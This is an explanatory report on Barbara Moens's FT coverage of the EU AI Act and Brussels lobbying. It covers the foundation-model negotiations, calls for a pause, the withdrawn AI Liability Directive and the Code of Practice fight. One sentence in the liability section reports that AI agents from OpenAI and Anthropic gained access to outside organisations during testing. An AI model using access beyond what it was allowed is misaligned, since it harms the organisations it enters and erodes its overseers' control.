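# Barbara Moens's reporting on the EU AI Act and tech lobbying in Brussels

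## Barbara Moens and the law she covers

Barbara Moens covers technology and competition policy in Brussels for the Financial Times (FT). Much of the news on her beat has been about the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to the risk an AI system or model poses. Since then, companies, governments and campaigners have argued over whether to apply the law as agreed, delay it or loosen it.

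Moens began her career covering Belgian politics for the national daily De Tijd. She then spent about five years at Politico Europe, a Brussels news outlet that covers EU policymaking. She appears to have started there as a reporter in November 2019, then become senior trade correspondent in November 2021 and chief EU correspondent in October 2023. The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists these posts and dates but does not pair them.

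Moens moved to the FT in January 2025. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, announced that she would cover competition and tech from "January" but gave no year. The year can be established from a copy of another item on the site, Ahmed's *Politico names Lynch Global Playbook author and associate editor*, which dates from 23 December 2024 and lists the announcement as three days old. The Capitol Forum's speaker profile, *Barbara Moens*, lists her subjects at the FT as competition policy, Big Tech, artificial intelligence and the EU's changing digital rules. She has also taught journalism in Brussels.

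Like many Brussels correspondents, she moderates policy debates. On 11 December 2025 she chaired one on Europe's approach to AI at a venue of the energy company E.ON. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Innovation Gambit*, the panel consisted of an official from the Commission's AI Office, a Green member of the European Parliament, and one representative each from Microsoft, E.ON and the trade body DigitalEurope. She asked the official, Gaspard Demur, how the EU could show the rest of the world that it still stood by its principles while it postponed parts of the AI Act. Demur called it a question of balance. Her question is not evidence of her own opinion, since moderators are expected to raise awkward points with officials.

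### How the AI Act works

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on a single text. Each settles its own position first. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet behind closed doors, in sessions called trilogues, and whatever they agree goes back to Parliament and the Council for a final vote. In the Council, a law of this kind needs a qualified majority, meaning 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Under the AI Act, the Commission also supervises the makers of general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities police most other uses of AI.

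The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on EU product safety law, with four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, lists nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the scraping of internet or CCTV images to build facial recognition databases. The Digital Omnibus, a later package to simplify EU digital laws, added the ninth, which covers AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

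High-risk systems, the tier below the banned uses, are AI systems used where errors can seriously harm people. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Companies that sell such systems must assess the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that they comply before the product goes on the market. The Act states these duties in fairly general terms and leaves most of the practical detail to separate technical standards, which companies can follow to show that a high-risk system meets the law. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), a law review article, calls the result a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law around a soft belly of standards.

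The third level carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Everything else, which is most AI, falls into the lowest level and has no new duties.

All four levels sort AI by what people use it for. That works for an exam-scoring program but much less well for a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, because the same model can do many different tasks, from writing poems to ranking job applicants. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for such models. The Act's rules for them were added late and, as *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* points out, depart from the rest of the framework.

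### The 2023 fight over foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the proposal was a year and a half old. Haber (2024), in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, argued that the chatbot almost derailed the law. Negotiators had to decide whether to regulate the underlying models, which they mostly called "foundation models" at the time, or only the products that companies built with them.

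The position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 would have required the makers of the models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models, register them in an EU database and, for models that generate text or images, publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The harms that worried lawmakers were already visible. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* cites the researchers Maham and Küspert, who put unreliability and lack of transparency first among the risks, and mentions lawyers in the United States and South Africa who had submitted court papers citing cases invented by a language model. Another argument for regulating the models was that a bank or hospital that builds a product on someone else's model cannot examine the training data or repair a flaw in the model, so rules that apply only to the bank or hospital may place duties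 on the party least able to meet them.

Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise. It and Parliament proposed a tiered approach with a stricter regime for "high-impact" models (Bareis, 2023), and the talks were making progress.

The talks stopped after several governments spoke against any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group on 9 November. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* reports that Parliament's representatives left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The most important opponents were France, Germany and Italy.

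On 18 November the three circulated a joint paper in which they argued, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, that the risks lie in the application of AI systems and not in the technology. They therefore wanted the Act to cover applications and a code of conduct to cover the models, an approach they called "mandatory self-regulation". Companies would publish technical sheets on each model (usually called model cards) describing how it works, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and sanctions would come only after repeated breaches of the code. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed out that the ChatGPT app could then fall under the Act's stricter rules, while GPT-4, the model underneath it, would not.

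Meyer attributed the three governments' change of course to European companies rather than OpenAI. Germany's government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, an AI firm with money from SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, who had been President Macron's digital economy minister until the year before, led lobbying for the French start-up Mistral. European industry in general lobbied against rules for the models, while the creative sector lobbied for them, mainly because it wanted to know what had gone into the training data. None of this proves that lobbying caused the reversal. The governments may have sincerely believed, as those firms were telling them, that heavy duties on models would finish off the few European companies trying to build them.

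Parliament reacted badly to the paper. One member told Politico it was a "declaration of war", according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023). Axel Voss, a German member, replied more usefully that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which Parliament was asking for anyway. He had a point, since both sides wanted documentation of the models. They disagreed over whether the duties would be in the law itself and whether anyone could punish a company the first time it ignored them.

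France, Germany and Italy also needed only one more state, of any size, to form a blocking minority in the Council. A blocking minority requires at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have close to half. GZERO Media was nearly right when it wrote that the three could form one.

The Commission then offered a compromise text that dropped the words "foundation models" and required the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer considered this "weak sauce" next to what Parliament wanted and thought the law might well slip into 2024, an election year. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November made no progress. The final trilogue opened on 6 December, was still stuck after 22 hours,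 and ended late on 8 December. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023) put the negotiations at 37 hours.

The deal had two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. In the Act's final wording, every maker of such a model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that very few models had reached in 2023. The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3%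 of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Parliament won on the principle, since the duties are in the law and carry fines. But France, Germany and Italy also got some of what they wanted. The lower tier looks much like their model cards, and open-source models, like those Mistral was releasing, are exempt from part of it. The heavy duties applied to very few companies at first. Companies can also show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which loosely resembles the code of conduct in the November paper but is backed by law.

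France and Germany kept pushing for looser duties on the most powerful models into the new year, with little effect on the text. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported. Parliament followed on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties were to start in stages:

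| Date | What the original law had starting |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for most high-risk systems; the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices; duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

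The first two dates stayed the same, but the dates for high-risk systems changed, and much of the later reporting is about them.

### What Moens wrote about it

The Org's dates appear to show that Moens became Politico's chief EU correspondent a month before the three governments circulated their paper. She was well placed to cover the fight, and Politico covered it heavily, but no AI Act story from her years there has come to light with her name on it, even as a co-author. *Inside global battle for AI* (2024), a repost of Politico's long March 2024 account of the global effort to regulate AI, credits Mark Scott, Gian Volpicelli, Mohar Chatterjee, Vincent Manancourt, Clothilde Goujard and Brendan Bordelon. Politico's coverage of the 2023 negotiations appears to be her colleagues' work, though a shared byline or a newsletter item of hers could still turn up.

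Her earliest traceable reporting on the AI Act was for the FT. Ben's Bites' *Draft proposal*, an entry on a news aggregator, names her as the author of the FT's November 2025 report that the Commission was proposing to pause parts of the Act under pressure from big tech companies and the US government. The FT report is paywalled, but The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big tech* (2025) appears to be the same article.

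Later that month the FT returned to the December 2023 talks in *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI*, a feature about how the law had gone wrong. Cooley, a law firm whose partner the feature quotes, published a notice with the same title (2025). Neither that notice nor Ben's Bites' *How the AI Act became a case study for critics* names a reporter. Moens may have written some or all of the feature, but without a byline this report credits it to the FT.

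## The case for lighter or later rules

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, European executives asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The signatories ran companies such as Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 of them. The FT counted 44 companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025), which does not name the FT's reporter. The list has since grown to 58 names, including a few from trade associations.

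The EU AI Champions Initiative organised the letter. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral, leads the initiative, but no American tech company signed, which helped the letter politically. heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* noted that most of the lobbying against the Act had so far come from large US companies, although more than 150 European executives had made a similar appeal in 2023.

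RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* pointed out that the executives never disputed the Act's principles. Their best argument was about technical standards. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a company that sells CV-sorting software would use the standards to learn what that means and how to test for it. The company could comply without them, but it would have to devise its own tests, hope that the authorities accepted them, and perhaps start again once the standards came out. That is easier for Airbus than for a firm with twenty employees. Small firms made the same complaint in their own open letter, DIGITAL SME's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, which warned that most of the standards were late and would not be ready when the high-risk duties began.

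Some governments agreed. At a ministerial meeting in early June, Czechia proposed a two-year delay and Germany was open to an extension, but Spain warned that simplification must not become deregulation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also wanted standards and guidelines in place before the rules applied.

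The argument works less well for general-purpose models, which the executives also wanted the pause to cover. They complained that the Code of Practice had not appeared. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) replied that the duties were in the Act itself, which had been public for a year, and that the Code was only one way of meeting them. They also noted that fines were still a year away and that many of the few companies facing the strictest duties had already published similar safety frameworks. A delay would therefore penalise the firms that had prepared on time. Neither writer is neutral. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that took part in drafting the Code, and Caroli used to advise Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act. Still, the dates and duties they cite are a matter of record. The executives'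 complaint about the Code was also fair, since it was due in May and the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

A pause would also have left others, such as job applicants rejected by faulty hiring systems, without the Act's protections against those systems for two more years. The executives wanted to use the time for "further simplification of the new rules", so critics had reason to expect the pause would end with a weaker law. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which civil society groups sent to the Commission on 9 July, opposed both for that reason.

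On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported. The EU later postponed the high-risk duties anyway, but did not change the start date for the rules on models.

The AI Act may not have been the companies' main problem. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on research among companies, found that they struggled most with overlapping EU laws. A maker of AI for hospitals, for instance, has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's rules on medical devices. The finding is hard to dismiss as hostile to business, because the German AI Association supported the full study, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), and its co-author Robert Kilian had signed the chief executives' letter on the association's behalf. A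 two-year pause would have delayed the overlap without removing it.

### Is AI a product?

Patrick Van Eecke, a partner at Cooley, raised a more basic objection in the FT's November 2025 feature, *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI*. He said the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat AI as a product rather than a constantly changing process.

Product safety law suits products like lifts, where the manufacturer tests a design, declares that it meets the rules and then sells the same lift for years. AI software may change every few weeks, and its behaviour depends partly on what users put into it. If a hiring program runs on another company's general-purpose model, it can change when that company updates the model, even if the program's seller has done nothing. Tests the seller ran in March may then not show much about the program employers are using in June.

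The Act makes some allowance for this. Sellers of high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after the sale and repeat the conformity check after a "substantial modification", unless they described the planned change in the original check. Makers of models with systemic risk must continually assess those risks. Van Eecke's criticism therefore fits the high-risk rules better than the law as a whole. How well it fits even those rules depends largely on which updates count as substantial, which a company that sells a program built on someone else's model may find very hard to judge.

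The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes research that found the EU's rules too heavy to keep up with the technology, and difficult to amend but not to remove. The researchers also found that the rules lacked ambition, so their work only partly supports the case for fewer rules. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes an interview in which Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's original draft, blamed "alarmism and time pressure" for the quality of the law. This is a fairer criticism of the rules for general-purpose models, which were added late, than of the high-risk rules, most of which were in the 2021 proposal.

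### Washington's complaints

American officials and companies also want lighter EU tech rules, but many of their complaints are about laws other than the AI Act. In September 2025, Moens and her FT colleague Henry Foy interviewed Andrew Puzder, the new US ambassador to the EU. Puzder wanted Brussels to prove that its digital rules did not punish American companies or restrict free speech, and to change them if it could not.

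The interview is paywalled, but according to the summary in heise's *Trump's EU ambassador demands change to EU rules*, Puzder was talking about the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms may treat rivals and users, and the Digital Services Act, which sets out what platforms must do about illegal and harmful content. The summary does not mention the AI Act.

Puzder accepted that Europe could pass whatever laws it liked, but he argued that a law can look neutral and still be meant to hurt foreign competitors. He gave his best evidence in December 2025, shortly before the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X. Bloomberg's *US Ambassador Slams EU Tech Rules as Musk's X Hit With Fine* (2025) reports him saying in an interview that the only substantial fines so far had gone to American companies.

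ITdaily's *US: "EU Must Prove that Digital Rules Don't Penalize US Firms"* gives the usual reply that the rules do not single out US companies. It says the EU investigates European companies too, but that Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and X face most of the strict duties because they dominate their markets. The Digital Markets Act selects companies largely by their size and number of users, and it also covers ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Puzder's claim about fines is too broad if it includes EU privacy law, under which Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025. He could answer that the legislators knew which companies their thresholds would catch. They may have, but a law against the abuse of market power will always apply mainly to companies that have it.

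Meta objects more specifically to a ruling against its "pay or consent" system, which offered Facebook and Instagram users in Europe a choice between paying for a subscription and accepting the use of their personal data for advertising. In April 2025 the Commission found that the system broke the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million. Fortune (2025) reported that this and a €500 million fine for Apple were the first under the law. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Commission was forcing the company to change its business model and in effect imposing a multibillion-dollar tariff. In the Commission's view, users do not consent freely if the only alternative costs money.

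Moens reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had raised the Digital Markets Act with President Trump. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far*, citing Bloomberg, similarly describes a White House meeting where the two men discussed both digital services taxes and the EU's rules for large platforms. Days later, Trump threatened tariffs on countries that have those taxes. The order of events suggests that Zuckerberg had some influence, at least on the taxes.

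None of this bears on whether the AI Act is a good law. A weaker Digital Markets Act would greatly benefit Meta and Apple, but it would not relieve makers of hiring software of their duties under the AI Act. By April 2026 Puzder was complaining about AI as well, but The Star's *US envoy warns EU won't win AI race 'bringing others down'* (2026) shows him reacting to EU plans to rely less on American cloud, AI and chip companies.

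Some Americans object to how Europe regulates AI. Vice President JD Vance criticised it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. At a G20 meeting in 2026, Musk said that new technology in the EU is generally "default illegal". That is not true of the AI Act, which places no new duties on most AI. Virkkunen replied in Axios' *EU tech chief: AI guardrails inevitable for U.S.* that the United States often ends up with similar safeguards through court cases and state laws.

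### Virkkunen's programme

Virkkunen's own case for lighter rules is milder. In early 2025 she said that Europe needs a "faster and simpler" environment to boost investments in AI (*European regulators move to relax some AI Act rules on developers' liability*). At Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki, she called the EU's AI and data rules too "bureaucratic" (The Stack, *EU tech chief says AI and data rules are too "bureaucratic"*). But she has not argued against having an AI law, and in October 2026 she said that regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

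Much of the economic argument behind her programme comes from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. In September 2024 he gave the Commission a report with 383 recommendations for making Europe more competitive. A year later, the FT reported that the EU had carried out only 11.2% of them, a figure it attributed to the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think-tank. The Irish Times reprinted the article, without naming the reporter, as *EU economy falls behind global rivals due to 'complacency', warns Mario Draghi* (2025). In a speech the same day, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), Draghi called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and proposed pausing the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood.

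The 11.2% figure is good evidence that the EU is slow, but it has very little bearing on the AI Act, since the recommendations range from energy to defence and many call for investment or new joint policies. A separate count by the group JEDI, two years after the report, also found poor progress. Euronews' *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows* (2026) quotes JEDI's scientific director as saying that the EU had not fully carried out a single key recommendation, although a third of the agenda would require only political courage and no money.

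The Commission has also tried to get more companies to use AI. In October 2025, Moens and Foy obtained a draft of its Apply AI strategy, which was meant to promote European AI tools and make the EU less dependent on American and Chinese technology. The Commission adopted the strategy a few days later. King & Spalding's *EU UK AI Round Up December 2025* (2025) describes the strategy's aim as speeding up the responsible use of AI in industry and public services.

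This side of the programme can go ahead without changes to the AI Act, and critics of deregulation want the Commission to focus on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the EU risked trading away democratic safeguards without dealing with the deeper obstacles to AI innovation in Europe. Virkkunen could fairly say that she is trying both to lighten the rules and to deal with those obstacles. It is still unclear whether a lighter law would bring in more investment, and neither Draghi's count nor the Apply AI strategy settles this.

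### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive was the clearest example of a draft law dropped under the new approach. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects a woman's loan application and her business fails. In most EU countries she would normally have to prove that someone was at fault, that she suffered a loss and that the fault caused it. She cannot examine the software, so she may lose her case even if she is right.

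Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* (2025) summarises what the directive would have changed. Once a claimant had made a plausible case, a court could have ordered the company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant then showed that the company had broken a relevant duty, such as the AI Act's rules on data quality, and that this had probably affected the system's decision, the court could have presumed the link between the two. The company could still have tried to disprove that link, and the claimant would still have had to show that the decision caused the loss. The directive would not have made anyone liable without fault.

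Sources give different dates for the Commission's withdrawal of the proposal because it happened in stages. According to the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), the Commission announced the plan and its reasons on 11 February 2025, approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October. Summer reports that call the withdrawal official refer to the July approval, and databases that date it to October refer to its publication.

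The Commission gave more than one reason for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive. In its work programme, it cited "no foreseeable agreement" on the text, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Virkkunen told the FT the same month that the aim was to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive, and officials denied that they had given in to American pressure. *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025) summarises the interview without naming the FT's reporter. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Virkkunen later argued the directive would have led to different rules in different member states.

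The lack of agreement is the most convincing of these reasons. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) judged the proposal's prospects already poor before Vance's speech in Paris, though it accepted that American opposition may have played a part. But Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025, had wanted to keep working on the text, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The argument about different national rules is weak because, although governments would have had some freedom in how they applied the directive, without it they keep 27 separate sets of liability rules.

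Axel Voss, who had worked on the AI Act in Parliament, disagreed that the Act made the directive unnecessary. He told IAPP that the Act tries to prevent harm, while the directive would have applied only after harm had happened. He suspected that industry lobbyists were behind the change of course. When Virkkunen appeared before Parliament's legal affairs committee in April 2025, members questioned her at length about the withdrawal. Agence Europe covered her appearance under the headline *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism*.

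People harmed by AI can still seek compensation under the EU's revised product liability law, which covers products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026 and does not require proof of fault. But it mainly compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the woman whose loan the bank refused.

The argument resumed in October 2026, after reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained access to outside organisations during testing. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Uuk said that Voss, Benifei and other members of Parliament saw gaps in the law that left people and businesses not fully protected. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that week that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from such agents.

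## The case for keeping the rules as agreed

Defenders of the AI Act made their case most fully in the dispute over the Code of Practice. The Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify which risks to test for or how. The Code's drafters would decide much of that, so lawmakers who had negotiated the Act were soon arguing about it again.

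### Who wrote the Code and what it requires

The Commission chose 13 independent experts to draft the Code (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025). They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the three systemic-risk groups, and their names come first on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies, academics, governments and campaign groups commented on the drafts. The first round had nearly 1,400 participants, according to Marcelin and Apraxine's briefing for Parliament, *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025).

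The finished Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter gives companies a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter commits them to taking technical steps to stop a model from reproducing protected works and to respecting robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs which pages to leave alone. Rights-holders complain that robots.txt was never meant for this purpose and gives them too few options, but Marcelin and Apraxine point out that rights-holders have not agreed on a replacement.

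The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to makers of models with systemic risk. They agree to test their models for such risks, give outside evaluators access to the most capable ones, keep monitoring them after release and report serious incidents.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

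### What the third draft changed

The experts published three drafts before the final version. The third, of 11 March 2025, was the most contentious because it split systemic risks into two lists. Companies had to assess everything on the first list, which covered cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second list contained risks "for potential consideration", including discrimination and threats to democratic processes.

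Meyer (2025) compared the three drafts in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The table adds the final Code.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Election disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Required | Required |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Required | Required, as a form of large-scale manipulation |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional as a risk to democracy, though "harmful manipulation" stayed on the required list |
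| Final Code, July 2025 | Companies must consider it, then decide whether it is a systemic risk | The same, with "harmful manipulation" still required |

For every required risk, a company had to define in advance a level of danger it would not accept and have a procedure for holding back a model that reached that level. After the move to the optional list, neither requirement would apply to discrimination unless the company chose to include it, as the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology noted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified, so they would not have filled the gap either.

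### The lawmakers' letter

On 25 March, the people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen to object. The FT disclosed the letter that day, and Meyer published it in full soon afterwards. According to Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules*, the FT also reported that EU officials were debating whether to make more of the rules voluntary, including those on false and violent content. Neither Meyer nor Computing names the FT's reporter, so it is unclear whether Moens wrote the story.

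The eight signatories included Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations, and Carme Artigas, who had led the Council's while she was a Spanish minister. The other six had represented their political groups in the talks: Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune for the centre-right, Petar Vitanov for the Socialists, Svenja Hahn for the liberals, and Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky for the Greens. The range matters because these groups disagree about much of tech policy. Voss, for example, is a Christian Democrat who has often complained about heavy regulation.

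The signatories mainly argued that a code cannot narrow a statute. The Act defines systemic risk to include harm to "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", and Parliament and the Council had agreed on that wording. If the Code made assessing such harm optional, its drafters would be changing the law without a vote. The signatories cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that only the legislature can decide the essential points of a law. They also accused the drafters of confusing the question of which makers fall under the stricter rules with the question of which risks those makers must address. A model's capabilities help determine whether its maker is covered, but the signatories argued that a covered maker has to deal with every systemic risk the model poses, whether or not an unusual capability causes it.

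The Code is voluntary and cannot repeal any part of the Act, which weakens the point about delegation. A company that ignored discrimination could still break the Act. But the Commission was going to decide whether the Code was an adequate way to comply, and if it approved a code with a gap, it would find it awkward to punish a company for following that code. MLex's *EU lawmakers eye legal fight if AI models code of practice misaligns* reported that lawmakers would consider suing the Commission if the Code contradicted the Act.

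Van Sparrentak put the political case more bluntly, writing on social media that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary," according to DutchNews.nl's *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*. That article attributes the change to the Commission, although the independent experts had written the draft.

The Commission did not answer the legal argument at the time. A spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would reply later and would not take a position until it saw the final text. At an FT event the same day, Virkkunen said the Code should help industry and smaller firms. Schaake was more welcoming and in effect thanked the signatories by noting their suggestions for better wording. Benifei met the AI Office's experts the same Tuesday and came away fairly optimistic.

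The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process on 2 April. De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, quotes the group's director general as saying the draft had no concrete measure to protect access to reliable information.

### Did the draft misread the Act?

The drafters had a reasonable answer. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that can help design a pathogen poses such a risk, but one that ranks women's CVs below men's may not, since much older and simpler software can do the same. On this reading, the experts were following the Act's definition, while the lawmakers were relying only on the part that supported their position.

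The drafters also thought that other rules dealt with these harms better, and pointed to the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, EU privacy law and the laws on large platforms. A practical argument also supports them, since the maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use of it. The maker can test whether the model gives instructions for making a nerve agent. But whether the model discriminates in hiring depends partly on what an employer asks it to do, so the employer or the seller of the hiring software may be better placed to check.

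CDT answered most of this. The rules for high-risk systems do not cover every product that uses a powerful model. For example, a general chatbot that gives worse careers advice to people who write in a particular dialect would probably not count as high-risk. Even where the rules apply, the seller has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the seller may be unable to remove it. The Digital Services Act's duties to assess risks to fundamental rights apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act has no such duties.

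CDT also disputed the idea that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research that found larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they got better at understanding the dialect.

That finding is a good reason to make companies assess discrimination before they rule it out, though it does not prove that every form of discrimination meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, is another reason, because it names harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation among the possible systemic risks. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do. The Act covers only "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so companies are not expected to foresee everything. The lawmakers therefore had a stronger case when they said that companies must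 consider these risks than when they implied that companies must treat all of them as systemic.

### What the protest achieved

The Code published on 10 July 2025 is close to that middle position. Its required list has the same four risks as the third draft, but companies must now also follow a set process to identify other systemic risks. They must consider threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, including discrimination and harm to democratic processes. The drafters kept the test that the lawmakers disliked, so a company can still conclude that a risk is not systemic, partly by asking whether the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

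The letter probably helped, although civil society groups had asked for much the same thing, and it is hard to separate their influence. The protest did less for the rest of the text. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that on 9 July, lawmakers from several parties complained about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency measures and about weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss likewise found that the final version had less detail on what companies should put in their risk frameworks.

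Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, still welcomed the result. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, they called it a "compromise" and a first layer of protection, but worried about how companies would apply it.

The FT reported the publication under the headline *EU pushes ahead with AI code of practice* and noted that the Code gave companies "some leeway" in identifying risks. The copy on the FT's Chinese site has no byline, and no known story about the Code carries Moens's name.

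The same FT article quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for many large tech companies, as saying that signatories would be worse off than non-signatories. This contradicts the Commission's claim that signing saves work. The association would be right if the AI Office accepted much less from companies that had not signed the Code, but then the Office would be failing to apply the Act evenly.

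### Who signed

Most of the large developers decided signing was worthwhile. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. By September 2026 the Commission's list had fallen to 21 full signatories, but it still included every company named here.

Some companies signed the Code despite their objections. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the company was still concerned that the Act and the Code would slow down AI in Europe. Mistral's chief executive had asked for a two-year pause only weeks earlier. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) took the signatures as evidence that tech companies will complain about Brussels's rules and then mostly try to comply with them.

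Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. TechInformed pointed out that no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Signing would have given Meta the legal certainty it says it wants. Meta and the lawmakers criticised the Code from opposite sides, but both thought its drafters had departed from the law.

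### Ribera and the trade deal

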